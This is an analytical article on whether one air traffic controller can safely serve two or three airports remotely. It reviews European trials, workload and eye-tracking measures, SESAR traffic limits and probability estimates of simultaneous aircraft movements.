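The message at minute 7 needs the most care. When the officer says that the runway is free, the pilot six miles from A also hears it on the linked frequency, and that pilot is expecting to hear about a runway 09 too. The call sign at the start shows whom the message is for, and the airport's name gives the pilot a second chance to notice that it concerns a different runway.

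Half a minute later the officer is talking to the aircraft on approach. The pilot taxiing at B can hear this and waits before asking anything. If the two airports were on separate frequencies, the pilot at B could easily interrupt with a question.

Priority changes at minute 10. Until then, the aircraft bound for A comes first because it is in the air and the one at B is on the ground. Seconds later, the aircraft at A has landed and the one from B is climbing, so B comes first, although the officer still has to make sure the aircraft at A leaves the runway. The officer has to look from the upper panorama to the lower one and back within that minute.

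Much of this pressure is due to chance. If the driver had needed eight minutes instead of three, the aircraft at A would have landed before the one at B could start to taxi. A controller could have produced the same sequence deliberately by holding the departure at B until the runway at A was clear.

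## What did the trials test, and what did they find?

Between 2014 and 2019, European air traffic providers ran trials to test whether one person could work two or three airports in this way. They reported that the participants coped. However, few people took part, the sessions were short, and the traffic was either light or simulated, so the trials are better evidence that the work is possible than that it is safe.

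The value of a result also depends on the type of trial. In a real-time simulation, the airports and aircraft exist only on a computer, so researchers can add as much traffic as they like and mistakes harm nobody. In passive shadow mode, the aircraft are real but the ordinary tower handles them. In the most demanding type, the remote operator is in charge and real pilots act on the operator's messages. Of the trials in the table, only the Irish one clearly did this.

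| Date | Airports | Traffic | Operators | Amount of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Røst and Værøy | Real, probably with local staff in charge | Not stated | Very low |
| June–September 2016 | Cork and Shannon | Real, with the remote controller in charge | 3 | Up to 500 aircraft in 50 exercises |
| 2017 | Budapest, Debrecen and Pápa | Simulated | 7 | Up to 30 movements an hour |
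| March 2018 | Three in Lithuania | Simulated | Not stated | Up to 22 movements in a run of up to 50 minutes |
| March 2018 | Røst, Haugesund and Bodø | Simulated | 3 | Rising over three scenarios |
| March 2019 | Budapest, Debrecen and Pápa | Real, with the ordinary towers in charge | One at a time | Whatever was flying |

### Two airports in 2014

Researchers had studied having one controller handle two airports at once before SESAR took it up. *Multiple Remote Tower for Single European Sky* (Kearney and Li, 2018) cites a 2011 study by Moehlenbrink and Papenfuss that showed it was possible. It also cites a 2013 study by Oehme, Leitner and Wittbrodt that found controllers put in more mental effort and detected less as the number of airports grew.

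DFS and LFV ran the first two SESAR exercises in mid-2014. SESAR JU describes these as a first assessment of whether the concept was feasible and the technology mature enough. It gives no traffic figures or detailed results, so the exercises provide little evidence.

Avinor followed in November with a trial covering Røst airport and the heliport at Værøy. SESAR JU's news item calls it a shadow mode trial, but its page on the finished concept calls it a live trial in which Bodø provided the service to both sites.

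It was most likely a shadow trial with real aircraft, because the news item is more specific about the method and people in this field sometimes use "live" for any trial outside a simulator. For example, Bruzek of Frequentis told International Airport Review about a "live validation" in Budapest in 2019, but Frequentis' *Multiplying operational efficiencies*, an advertorial, describes that trial as passive shadow mode.

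Even if the officer in Bodø was in charge, the trial tested little simultaneous traffic. Avinor used two sites so quiet that, if aircraft moved at both, one could safely wait while the officer dealt with the other. The participants liked the picture and found it sharper than the view from a local tower. SESAR JU reports that the infrared and zoom cameras improved their situational awareness in good and bad visibility. These findings are about the cameras and would apply equally to a remote tower serving one airport. The only finding about serving two airports is that the traffic needs careful management.

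Lasse Ørnebakk, Avinor's coordinator for the exercise, said that even former sceptics now thought the solution feasible, and that staff from the Norwegian authority were positive too. SESAR considered the results, together with earlier simulations, sufficient to support a decision to develop the concept industrially. That decision was reasonable for two very quiet airfields, but the results provide little evidence about airports where the second aircraft cannot wait.

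### Measuring workload and awareness

Besides asking about the equipment, researchers have to measure how hard the operator is working. The simplest tool is a workload scale, on which operators rate how demanding a session was. On the widely used NASA Task Load Index, they rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think the task went. The workload score is the average of these six ratings. On another scale common in air traffic research, operators give a single rating every few minutes, from 1 for underused to 5 for overloaded. This records short peaks that would disappear in an average over the whole session.

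Researchers can measure situational awareness in a similar way. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, operators rate how much attention the situation demanded (D), how much attention they had to give (S, for supply), and how well they understood it (U). The score is U − (D − S). An operator who rates understanding at 6, demand at 3 and supply at 5 scores 8. If a second airport raises demand to 5 and changes nothing else, the score falls to 6.

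But operators can't account for what they missed when they rate their own awareness, so one who never noticed a vehicle on the runway at the second airport may still feel fully aware. In a simulator, researchers can check this by freezing the session, blanking the screens, and asking where each aircraft and vehicle is. With real traffic they can't stop the session, so they have to rely on ratings or on watching what the operator does.

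Eye tracking is one way to observe the operator, who wears a headset with one camera pointed at the pupil and another at the scene. Software then works out where the operator is looking. A fixation is a pause of the eye on one spot, often for two or three tenths of a second, and a saccade is the quick jump to the next spot. Many fixations on a display suggest that the operator relies on it, and long ones may mean its information is hard to take in. However, a person can look straight at something without noticing it. The pupil also widens with mental effort, but it reacts to light as well.

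### Cork and Shannon from one desk in Dublin

The Irish demonstration is the best documented of the trials. From June to September 2016, controllers in Dublin handled real traffic at Cork and Shannon, both more than 100 nautical miles away. The Irish Aviation Authority (2017), which provided air traffic services at all three airports, believed this was the world's first trial of a single air traffic controller working several remote towers. It may be right, since Avinor's 2014 trial used flight information officers rather than controllers. But Kearney and Li mention that the Italian provider ENAV tested multiple mode at around the same time, serving Milan Linate from Milan Malpensa.

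Cork had 50,242 movements in 2016 and Shannon had 25,059, far more than most of the airports served from Bodø. But the exercises took place when traffic was low, and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that they began with volumes similar to those at night. When the team first put a single controller in charge of aircraft in the air at both airports, it planned for fewer than three aircraft in total. Over the whole trial, up to 500 aircraft took part in 50 exercises, an average of at most ten per exercise.

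Each airport normally has an air movement controller, who handles the runway and the aircraft in the air, and a surface movement controller, who handles aircraft and vehicles on the rest of the manoeuvring area, so two airports have up to four jobs. Of the 50 exercises, the first five covered only ground movements, the next 15 added aircraft in the air, and the last 30 increased the traffic.

In 30 of the 50 exercises listed in Kearney and Li, one person had the air movement job for both airports. Eleven of those started with a separate position for each airport and merged them later. One person did all four jobs at some point in only six exercises. The remaining 20 were practice or tests of other arrangements, such as two controllers at one airport. Some of the 50 continued the previous exercise.

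Only three controllers took part, all licensed for both airports. Twenty minutes before taking over, the controller in Dublin phoned the local tower to compare flight details, and the handover briefing followed ten minutes later. Qualified controllers stayed at their desks in the local towers throughout, ready to take over if the remote service failed.

#### The safety assessment

The provider needed approval before it could try any of this with passengers on board. It followed a method from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, that has four stages:

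- The safety plan sets out what the team will check, when, and what it will submit to the regulator.
- The functional hazard assessment lists what the system has to do, what could go wrong, and how serious the effects would be. The worse the effect, the rarer the hazard has to be.
- The preliminary system safety assessment turns those limits into requirements for the equipment, the procedures and the people, and argues that the design can meet them.
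- The system safety assessment collects the evidence that the finished system does meet them, and covers the move into service.

For example, if a frozen picture could lead a controller to clear an aircraft onto an occupied runway, the hazard assessment limits how often the picture may freeze. The next stage might require an alarm that goes off when the video stops. The team also kept a log of unforeseen hazards open until the last exercise.

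The regulator, which was the authority's own Safety Regulation Division, received each document as the team finished it. The same organisation therefore ran and approved the trial, though through separate divisions. The UN's civil aviation organisation and EASA audit the Irish regulator. Approval by a separate body would have been more independent, but the arrangement doesn't show that the assessment was weak.

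#### Two aircraft at once

Kearney and Li count two movements as simultaneous if they are less than 60 seconds apart. The records give each landing a single time, but a controller watches the aircraft closely from the final approach until it is stable on the runway. Two landings less than a minute apart therefore need the controller's attention at the same time.

For two arrivals, their guideline was that the first aircraft should be stable on its runway before the second is within one nautical mile of touchdown at the other airport. At 120 knots, an aircraft covers that mile in 30 seconds, so two landings 45 seconds apart could meet the guideline and still count as simultaneous.

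Kearney and Li warn that the guideline may be hard to follow when aircraft approach at different speeds. For example, an airliner seven miles from Shannon at 140 knots would land 45 seconds before a light aircraft five miles from Cork at 80 knots, so a controller who goes by distance alone would get the order wrong. They suggest letting the controller use professional judgement about when to clear the second aircraft to land. For two departures, they suggest leaving more time between clearances so that the controller can watch each aircraft accelerate and lift off.

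The guideline works only if the controller can delay something. In one exercise, two arrivals in sequence were manageable, but the team noted that activity at one airport, especially if unexpected, could delay traffic at the other. Controllers were also uncomfortable keeping vehicles waiting. In an ordinary tower they very rarely had to delay a reply to a driver, and here they knew the driver was waiting only because of something at another airport.

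#### Errors and difficulties

Kearney and Li report no safety occurrences in any of the 50 exercises. They record one clear slip, when a controller pressed the wrong button on the radio panel. They do not count smaller errors, such as missed calls or late replies, and those counts would have been more informative than the absence of serious events.

Radio was the main difficulty. A controller doing all four jobs worked four frequencies and listened to two more from the neighbouring approach units. The noise surprised the team, and Kearney and Li conclude that such a controller is more likely to miss a call. Unlike those in the Norwegian trial, the channels were not cross-coupled, so the Irish experience is partly a reason to link them.

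The display also caused problems. It squeezed the full 360 degrees around the airport into a curve of 208 degrees, so from the middle of the curve an aircraft looks only about 58% as wide as it does from the tower. Controllers had trouble with small aircraft and fast-climbing ones. They had to use the zoom camera continuously for parts of the airfield more than 1.5 kilometres from the cameras. When two controllers shared the display, they also shared one mouse pointer, so one sometimes had to wait for the other to finish using the zoom.

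Depth was another potential issue. In three exercises, the team observed that it was easier to judge one aircraft's position relative to another from the local tower. The Irish experience suggests that people judge depth less well on a flat screen, at least with a compressed picture, though EASA is right that they can do it.

Other parts of the equipment also helped. The controller could choose how much of the display to give each airport, and the display marked Cork in green and Shannon in red. Once a controller had cleared one aircraft to enter a runway, the electronic strips blocked clearance for a second. This helps guard against forgetting an aircraft at the airport the controller isn't looking at, which the towers' paper strips could not do.

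#### What the eye tracking found

Kearney and Li also used eye tracking to see how controllers divided their attention between four displays. These are the averages:

| Display | Fixations | Length of a fixation | Pupil size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance picture | 46.7 | 0.27 seconds | 81.5 pixels |
| Panorama | 44.0 | 0.28 seconds | 79.6 pixels |
| Electronic flight strips | 21.4 | 0.23 seconds | 77.1 pixels |
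| Radio panel | 13.7 | 0.29 seconds | 85.2 pixels |

Controllers directed 35% of their fixations at the panorama, which is meant to replace the tower window, and about as many at the surveillance picture. This fits the earlier point that cameras are of little use until an aircraft is close. Controllers' pupils were widest when they looked at the radio panel, which is consistent with the complaints about too many frequencies. But the panel and the panorama probably differ in brightness, which could also explain part of the difference in pupil size.

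The data don't support much more than that. Only three controllers took part, so the 30 to 35 cases behind each average must be separate recordings of the same few people. The statistical tests treat them as if they came from 30 to 35 different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The recordings also seem to be short, since multiplying the number of fixations by their length gives only about 34 seconds of looking in each.

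Kearney and Li found no significant difference in fixation length between the four displays. They still attribute the short fixations on the flight strips to good display design and the long ones on the radio panel to the number of frequencies, but these differences may be due to chance. They also describe the same averages once as coming from aircraft in sequence at Cork and once as coming from simultaneous arrivals at two airports. They have no recordings from an ordinary tower, so we cannot tell from their figures whether a second airport changes how controllers look at the first.

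In a 2023 book chapter quoted by IFATCA, Kearney, Li and Braithwaite, from the same group, still call effective visual scanning the main safety concern in designing multiple remote tower workplaces, because one controller takes over tasks that up to four people used to do.

#### Was the service as safe as before?

Kearney and Li conclude that the remote service was at least as safe as the local towers, but the trial was far too small to show this. If each aircraft has a chance p of being involved in a safety occurrence, the chance of seeing none among n aircraft is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 500 aircraft, this stays above 5% as long as p is below about 0.6%, or one aircraft in 167. So a trial without any occurrences is compatible with a rate that would mean about 450 occurrences a year at Cork and Shannon's 2016 traffic levels.

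The true rate is almost certainly far lower, but the trial was too small to show this. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000 with the same confidence, the controllers would have had to handle about 300,000 movements without an occurrence, which is four years of all the traffic at both airports. Also, not all of the 500 aircraft flew while one controller was handling both airports.

The conclusions about workload are inconsistent. Kearney and Li state that multiple mode had no negative effect on human performance. But they report that workload rose compared with the local towers, and that their results agree with the 2013 finding that mental effort rises and detection gets worse as the number of airports increases. They call for training, extra staff, or new procedures to address this. By "no negative effect" they probably mean that controllers still managed the light traffic in the exercises.

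The authority's public conclusion was narrower than the paper's. RTÉ reported the authority's view that, with carefully designed procedures, one controller could almost certainly serve more than one "low volume" airport at the same time. The paper refers to "two medium airports". Cork and Shannon are medium-sized, but they had low traffic volumes during the exercises, so the trial supports the narrower conclusion.

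### Three airports in the simulator

In SESAR's next project, the providers returned to simulators to test three airports per controller. In 2017, seven Hungarian civil and military controllers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) in Braunschweig each handled Budapest, Debrecen and the military airfield at Pápa alone, with up to 30 movements an hour. Researchers from DLR and Frequentis recorded where the controllers looked, assessed safety and efficiency, and asked them about workload, situational awareness and whether they found the system acceptable.

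IFATCA points out that most of the 30 movements an hour across the three airports were at Budapest. If Budapest had 24 of them, for example, the other two airports would have averaged three each, or one every 20 minutes. This is more like one busy airport with two quiet ones than like the pairs of small airports that Avinor combines. It may be harder in one respect, because a controller who is busy with Budapest can easily forget Pápa. But the result doesn't show that one person can handle 30 movements an hour spread evenly over three airports.

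Some of the controllers had reservations. IFATCA quotes one who thought the concept needed a lot more research and development before it would be "really safe, useful and efficient". Another enjoyed the simulation but expected intensive technical work, as well as procedural and legal work.

In March 2018, the Lithuanian provider Oro Navigacija ran a similar test at Braunschweig. The SESAR Joint Undertaking reports that individual controllers handled four scenarios, each with up to 22 movements, in runs of up to 50 minutes. If the busiest scenario lasted the full 50 minutes, the rate was about 26 movements an hour. But the count includes both ground movements and flights, so it can't be compared directly with the Hungarian figure of 30. The controllers had labels over the panorama and a planning tool for their flight strips, and experts assessed safety, workload and the controllers' general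 well-being.

In the same month, Avinor and the supplier Indra tested simulated versions of Røst, Haugesund and Bodø. Three experienced controllers each worked three scenarios of increasing traffic and complexity. Indra built a timeline of upcoming traffic for the test, much like the one in the Frequentis prototype. The researchers then used interviews and questionnaires to ask about situational awareness, workload, operational constraints, and which tools had helped.

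The aviation journalist Alan Dron reported the first result, that a single controller could work more than one airport at the same time. The test included three airports, but this result doesn't show whether one controller could handle all three or how the controllers performed in the hardest scenario. If they worked the scenarios in order of difficulty, they had the most practice before the hardest one, which could have hidden some of the extra workload.

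Practice made a difference in the trials that Frequentis supported. Bruzek told International Airport Review that controllers gained confidence with every exercise and ended up handling far more traffic than these airports normally have. Testing controllers who have had some practice is fair, because a provider would train its staff before giving them three airports. But the published accounts give less prominence to the first sessions, which would show how controllers cope when they are new to the work or have been away from it.

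Simulators can also produce events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for in live operations. According to Bruzek, controllers worked through heavy snowfall, unusual winds, emergencies, and the failure of a panorama display. This is an important addition to the Irish trial, in which the team left Cork to its local tower during one exercise because visibility was low. However, people in a simulator expect something to go wrong within the hour, unlike an operator in the fifth quiet hour of a shift.

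CORDIS's *Remote airport-tower concept proven and ready for deployment* reports that, overall, workload was neither too high nor too low and no "blocking" safety issues arose. This is a fairly weak test, since "blocking" covers only problems serious enough to stop the concept. The project did identify possible problems and recommended ways to deal with them. CORDIS gives no workload scores and does not name the scale, so readers can't tell how close the controllers came to being overloaded.

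### Real aircraft at three Hungarian airports

In March 2019, the test with Budapest, Debrecen and Pápa moved from the simulator to real traffic. A controller from the provider HungaroControl sat at a module in Budapest whose screens showed all three airports. Frequentis counted this as its fifth validation of multiple mode since 2017 and the first outside a simulator.

The trial was passive, so controllers in the ordinary towers gave all the instructions. This is a good way to test whether the cameras, radio links and flight data work together for three real airports, where weather and pilots are less predictable than in a simulation. But it tests little of the remote controller's work, because the remote controller doesn't have to decide anything, speak to pilots, or remember what the pilots agreed to do.

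The bias probably runs in both directions. A passive controller does none of the talking, so the work feels lighter than active control would. But that controller also can't hold a departure at Debrecen to keep it away from a landing at Budapest, so more movements may coincide than if one person were managing all three airports. Since there is no way to tell which effect is larger, workload ratings from a passive trial are weak evidence about the workload of active control.

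A passive trial can show that the picture and the data reach the desk in a usable form, which is a necessary first step, but it cannot prove that permanent multiple mode operation is possible. Frequentis nevertheless writes that the trial proved such operation possible with its support tools.

### How good is the evidence?

These trials all had similar results, despite involving different providers, suppliers, countries and equipment, so one especially good system or team is unlikely to explain their success. They are convincing evidence that a trained controller can work two or three airports for an hour or so when traffic is light or moderate. They are much weaker evidence on whether most controllers could do it, whether they could do it all day, and how often something would go wrong.

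The small number of participants seriously limits the first of these. Even if all seven Hungarian controllers coped and were a random sample of their colleagues, the result would be compatible with about a third of controllers being unable to do the work, using the same 5% threshold as before. With three participants, as in Ireland and in Indra's test, it would be compatible with more than 60% being unable to.

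The controllers in the trials were probably not a random sample either. People who agree to try a new way of working tend to be more curious about it than average, and providers have reason to send capable staff to a trial that visitors will watch. Dron describes the three controllers in Indra's test as experienced, and the Irish ones already had ratings for both airports. A centre that used multiple mode every day would also need it to work for controllers who are newly qualified, tired or unenthusiastic.

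Short sessions can't test how well operators stay alert through long periods without traffic, which is one of the main problems at quiet airports. The busiest Lithuanian scenario packed nearly a day's traffic for two of the quieter Bodø airports into less than an hour. This was a sensible way to look for overload, but it could not show whether an operator would still notice a vehicle where it shouldn't be after two hours without seeing an aircraft.

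The trials also lack good comparisons. The published accounts of the three-airport trials don't describe a test in which the same controllers handled the same number of movements at one, two and three airports, in varying order. Without such a test, it's hard to say whether a high workload came from the amount of traffic or from having to switch between airports.

Almost everyone who paid for, ran or reported the trials had an interest in the outcome. Frequentis and Indra sell the systems. The Irish Aviation Authority expected to need four fewer controllers, saving £400,000 a year, by serving Cork and Shannon from Dublin, and Kearney was its director of operations and strategy when he and Li wrote their paper. SESAR helped to fund the work and then judged whether it had succeeded. Phrases like "proven" and "at least as safe" therefore deserve less trust than the measurements they are based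 on. These interests don't make the results false, though, and Kearney and Li are quite open about the difficulties they saw.

IFATCA, the sharpest critic, also has an interest in the outcome because it represents controllers, and multiple mode would reduce the number of controller jobs. In 2025 it reported that its committee could find no documents to support EASA's 2017 statement that there was already enough information to guide safe implementation. Its remote tower task force found no credible studies of multiple mode. That finding goes too far, since the Irish trial at least put one controller in charge of real traffic, and its methods were published. But IFATCA is right that none of this evidence establishes how often multiple mode would lead to an accident.

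More simulations would not have changed this much, although a 2021 trial extended the method to a whole centre with 15 simulated airports. The missing data was from ordinary daily service, which the trial at Bodø has offered a chance to collect since February 2026. If each of the eight airports in that trial has only 5,000 movements a year, together they have about 770 a week, more than the number of aircraft in the entire Irish demonstration.

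## What sets the limit: the number of airports, the traffic, or movements at the same moment?

The load on one operator depends mostly on how many movements need attention at the same moment and how much attention each takes. Annual traffic matters because simultaneous movements are more frequent at busier airports. The number of airports seems to matter less, but the published trials have not separated its effect from the effect of traffic.

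### SESAR's published limits

SESAR's concept allows up to three airports per module. The European plan for modernising air traffic management, on the eATM Portal, has the most detailed traffic figures:

| | Two airports | Three airports |
|---|---|---|
| Movements per year | 15,000 to 45,000 | Up to 15,000 |
| Movements per hour, in the air and on the ground | Up to 20 at peak | Up to 15 |
| Simultaneous movements in total | 6 | 4 |

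The hourly and simultaneous figures include vehicles as well as aircraft. The plan labels the whole objective "initial" and says some aspects need further validation. The figures therefore describe the traffic SESAR expects a module to handle, and no regulator has approved them as limits.

Other SESAR sources give 40,000 as the upper annual figure for two airports, which is probably correct. The plan's 2022 edition, also on the eATM Portal, links its figures to PJ.05-02, a SESAR "solution" (a concept that has completed SESAR's trials), but the SESAR Joint Undertaking gives 40,000 for the same solution in its account of the Norwegian trial. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution PJ.05-W2-35 Contextual Note V3* (2023), which describes the follow-up solution for whole centres, also uses 40,000 as a class boundary. It defines "Small" airports as those with 15,000 to 40,000 movements a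 year under instrument flight rules, the rules most airline flights follow, and "Other" airports as those with fewer than 15,000. Neither class ends at 45,000, so the plan's figure may be a mistake.

The classes suggest that the annual figures apply to each airport separately. Two airports at the top of the range would then have 80,000 movements a year together, or about 14 an hour over a 16-hour day, which leaves little room for busier hours before traffic reaches the peak of 20. Three airports with 15,000 each would average about eight an hour, roughly half their hourly limit.

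The classes count only instrument flights, so an airport can be busier than its class suggests. The note lists Cork as a candidate for a pair, for example, though Cork had 50,242 movements of all kinds in 2016. Other candidates for pairs include Malmö, Visby and Dresden, and the note suggests Kiruna, Haugesund, Bodø and Debrecen for groups of three. Most of the airports served from the Bodø centre are far below all these limits, with 5,000 to 10,000 movements a year each, or at most 20,000 for a pair.

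Licensing may limit the number of airports before workload does. EASA reports that, on current experience, a controller can safely maintain qualifications for three airports at a remote centre. SESAR's solution for whole centres assumes four.

### Low and medium density

SESAR also classifies airports by traffic density. In the definitions that EASA quotes, a low-density airport rarely has two aircraft moving at once and typically uses little of its capacity. A medium-density airport frequently has more than one aircraft moving and uses a moderate share of its capacity. The UN's civil aviation organisation defines density differently.

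The definitions don't put a number on "rarely" or "frequently". They are still closer to the operator's problem than an annual total, because they are based on how often aircraft move at the same time. EASA concludes from SESAR's trials that one operator can serve two low-density airports at once. It does not extend that conclusion to medium-density airports or to groups of three airports.

### What counts as simultaneous

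Researchers define "simultaneous" differently, so handling six movements at once may be more manageable for one person than it sounds. In the Irish trial, Kearney and Li meant two movements less than 60 seconds apart. Dahlberg and colleagues mean two movements in the same five-minute slot. Hagl, Friedrich and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Simultaneous Movements on the Perception of Safety, Workload and Task*, count all the movements on the radio frequency at the time.

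Under that last definition, an aircraft ten miles out, another taxiing, a third asking for its clearance and a snowplough on the runway could count as four simultaneous movements, even though the operator might deal with them one after another. Two landings 30 seconds apart are only two movements, but the operator has to watch both in the same half minute.

These differences lead to very different limits. Dahlberg and colleagues never let one module serve two airports whose traffic clashes, and they cite controllers who found some combinations of departures and landings "impossible to handle". SESAR's figure of six would make no sense under such a rule, but it is more plausible if most of the six are taxiing, waiting or still far away.

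### Does the number of airports matter in itself?

EASA reports that in SESAR's trials, total traffic and complexity generally affected workload more than the number of airports did. One busy airport can therefore be harder work than two quiet ones. Complexity here includes the mix of aircraft and vehicles and the airport's layout.

This finding is useful, but it doesn't show that the number of airports has no effect. It also concerns workload, and an operator who feels comfortable may still miss something at the airport that is out of view. Providers also can't use it to work out how much traffic to give up when they add a third airport.

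Hagl and colleagues looked at this more closely in the Lithuanian simulation of March 2018. Six controllers took turns serving three simulated airports with 24 flights an hour, after a pretest in which 30 had proved too many. While one worked, a colleague watched, rated how well the situation was going, and asked the controller for a workload rating. The averages were:

| Simultaneous movements | Situations rated | Controller's workload (1 to 5) | Observer's rating (1 to 10) |
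|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 31 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 47 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 23 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

On the workload scale, 5 means excessive. On the observer's scale, ratings of 4 or higher mean that the controller has to accept delays, and ratings of 7 or higher mean that safety suffers. No rating on either scale went above 4. Both averages rise with each additional movement up to five. The dip at six movements is probably due to chance, because those averages come from only six situations.

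But the workload ratings are probably too low. Hagl and colleagues suspect that the controllers did not want to admit to a colleague how busy they were, or that they took 1 to mean "fine" and counted up from there. Afterwards the controllers said they would not feel comfortable handling this traffic alone at three real airports. The increase in ratings from two movements to five is therefore more informative than the ratings themselves.

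After every run, the controllers also rated the difficulty of each kind of traffic from 0 to 6. For a mix of arrivals and departures, the average was 1.9 when two airports were involved and almost 3 when all three were. But Hagl and colleagues note that a third airport also made more simultaneous movements likely. They think the number and type of tasks very likely explain the difference, and they propose comparing one, two and three airports with the same amount of simultaneous traffic, which the trials did not do.

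They also report correlations of about 0.9 between the number of airports and the difficulty ratings, but the averages and spreads in the same study fit only correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. The higher figure may instead describe how closely each controller's ratings for two airports matched their ratings for three.

Designers treat an extra airport as a load in itself. When a module goes from two airports to three, SESAR's limits fall from 20 movements an hour to 15, and from six simultaneous movements to four. *Multiple Remote Tower Centre*, Gustavsson's presentation on a system from the Swedish manufacturer Saab, describes a workload tool that adds load for simultaneous movements and more for having two or three airports in a module. This may just be caution, but a third airport could plausibly be tiring even when it is quiet, because the operator has another panorama to scan and another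 runway, wind and set of procedures to remember.

### How often two airports need attention at once

To estimate how often movements overlap, suppose an airport has 7,500 movements a year, the middle of the range at Bodø, and is open 16 hours a day. The rate λ is then 7,500 ÷ (365 × 16), or about 1.28 movements an hour. If each movement needs ten minutes of attention, τ is one sixth of an hour.

If movements come at random, the chance that none began in the past ten minutes is exp(−λτ). The airport is active the rest of the time:

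p = 1 − exp(−λτ) = 1 − exp(−0.214) ≈ 0.19

A single airport therefore needs attention about 19% of the time (p). If a second airport has the same traffic and the two are independent, both are active p² of the time, which is about 4%, or 36 minutes a day. With three airports, at least two are active 3p²(1 − p) + p³ of the time, which is about 10%, or an hour and a half a day. All three are active for about seven minutes a day.

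The same formulas give these results for other amounts of traffic:

| Airports | Movements a year at each | Total movements a year | Time with at least two airports active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 4% |
| 2 | 11,250 | 22,500 | 8% |
| 3 | 7,500 | 22,500 | 10% |
| 2 | 15,000 | 30,000 | 12% |
| 3 | 15,000 | 45,000 | 28% |
| 2 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 46% |

Doubling the traffic at two airports roughly triples the overlap. Spreading the same 22,500 movements over three airports instead of two raises the overlap only from 8% to 10%. The amount of traffic therefore has a larger effect than the number of airports sharing it, which fits the finding EASA reports.

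If movements occur at random, the chance that any two coincide depends only on the total number. With 15,000 movements a year, at least two would be in progress 7% of the time, whether they use one airport or two. But aircraft at a single airport have to take turns on the runway. In Dahlberg and colleagues' Swedish data, no airport has more than one movement in a five-minute slot. Landings at different airports aren't kept apart in this way, so a second airport makes the worst coincidences more likely.

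The calculation also casts doubt on some of SESAR's terms. The SESAR Joint Undertaking elsewhere describes low-density airports as handling fewer than 40,000 movements a year. An airport with close to 40,000 would have two or more movements in progress almost a third of the time, which is too often to fit the word "rarely" in the definition. At 15,000 the share is 7%, which fits much better.

The result depends heavily on the assumed ten minutes, and an operator watches an aircraft more closely in some of those minutes than in others. If only two of them need full attention, such as the last part of an approach and the landing, two airports with 7,500 movements each need full attention at the same time for less than two minutes a day. The operator can therefore manage most of the 36 minutes, provided that the easier tasks can fit around the harder ones.

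### Why real traffic is different

Real flights aren't spread randomly through the day. Airlines often schedule flights to small towns in the morning and evening, so that passengers can spend a working day in the city. Suppose each of two airports still has about 20 movements a day, but 16 of them fall within four peak hours. Both airports are then active at once 24% of the time during the peaks and less than 1% of the time outside them. The average for the day rises only from 4% to 6%, so a provider that looked only at the average would miss the workload problem at the peaks.

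Timetables also repeat, so if both airports have a departure at 07:00, the two flights clash every day. Moving one to 07:20 would prevent the clash as long as both flights are on time. Airlines have no particular reason to space the flights this way. As Dahlberg and colleagues note, they plan each flight around its own origin and destination, without considering that the same operator may also serve another airport.

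Their counts for five Swedish airports show that six of the ten possible pairs had clashes, meaning movements at both airports in the same five-minute slot, on at least 359 of the 366 days in 2016. The worst pair had them every day. The counts also imply that all ten pairs had clashes on at least 103 days. Under the rule that clashing airports can never share a module, a centre would have needed five modules for the five airports on those days.

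Delays can create a clash or remove one. If flights run late for unrelated reasons, the traffic becomes more random, which makes the simple calculation more accurate. But delays often have a common cause. If fog closes a hub for an hour, flights to both airports may leave together when it clears and arrive together. Neighbouring airports can also get the same snow, so both runways need ploughing at the same time.

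An aircraft that visits airports A and B on one route usually reduces overlap. It can't land at B while it is still on the ground at A, and if it leaves A late it also reaches B late, so the two movements stay apart. On a very short flight, the pilot may need landing information for B while the operator is still following the climb-out from A, but the operator then has only one aircraft to track.

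The calculation is therefore only a starting point. EASA expects a provider to assess how likely simultaneous movements are, and what effect they would have, before introducing multiple mode. The best basis for this assessment would be a log of actual movements at the airports, including the unscheduled flights and vehicles that a timetable leaves out.

### What makes a movement costly

Counting movements also gives a routine airline arrival the same weight as a student pilot's first solo landing. Josefsson, Jakobi and colleagues (2018) cite LFV traffic patterns in *Identification of Complexity Factors for Remote Towers* showing that instrument flights account for only 40% of the workload at smaller airports. Ground traffic, bad weather, the season, extra flights and flights under visual flight rules also add to the workload.

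Under visual flight rules, pilots navigate and avoid other aircraft by looking outside. Many of these flights are in light aircraft and follow no timetable. Indra, which supplies the traffic system at Bodø, found that operators must monitor a light aircraft more closely than a scheduled instrument flight, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking. The Lithuanian controllers also said visual flights were one reason traffic at three airports was harder to handle than at two. A training flight can be especially demanding because it may circle the airport for half an hour, landing and taking off again every few minutes.

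An airport's layout affects how long each movement lasts. Without a parallel taxiway, aircraft have to taxi along the runway, and Indra found that operators spend more time monitoring them there. Taxiing 1,600 metres at 15 knots takes about three and a half minutes. If every movement at both airports needed that much extra attention, the overlap in the example would rise from 4% to 6% with no additional flights. SESAR also mentions airports where only one runway has an instrument landing system, the radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway, so arrivals to another runway need a different type of approach.

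In snow, ploughs may occupy the runway while the operator reports its condition and answers more questions from pilots. The SESAR Joint Undertaking warns that tasks like weather monitoring, coordination of snow clearing and fault-finding reduce the amount of traffic that one controller can handle. A winter day with ten flights could well be harder than a summer day with twenty, although the summer day would count twice as much towards an annual limit.

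#### Which combinations are hardest

Josefsson, Jakobi and colleagues studied which events cause trouble when they coincide. They used an earlier simulation by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), in which one controller at a time served both Erfurt and Braunschweig. Twelve controllers, acting as observers, rated 222 situations on a scale from 1 to 10. A rating of 7 or more meant the working controller would have reduced situational awareness or could not handle the situation.

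With both airports constantly on screen, 17 of 65 pairs of events had an average rating of at least 7. These are some of them:

| Events at the same time | Average rating |
|---|---|
| An approach and a traffic conflict at one airport | 9.5 |
| A landing and a go-around (a pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away) | 9.0 |
| Two approaches | 8.0 |
| A departure and a high volume of traffic | 7.5 |
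| A departure and a technical problem | 7.0 |
| A taxiing aircraft and a traffic conflict at one airport | 7.0 |

Eight of the 17 pairs include a conflict at one airport. The 17 do not include two simultaneous landings, the usual example of a difficult situation. A second movement is apparently most dangerous when the operator is already dealing with a problem at one airport, because the operator must still do the routine task at the other.

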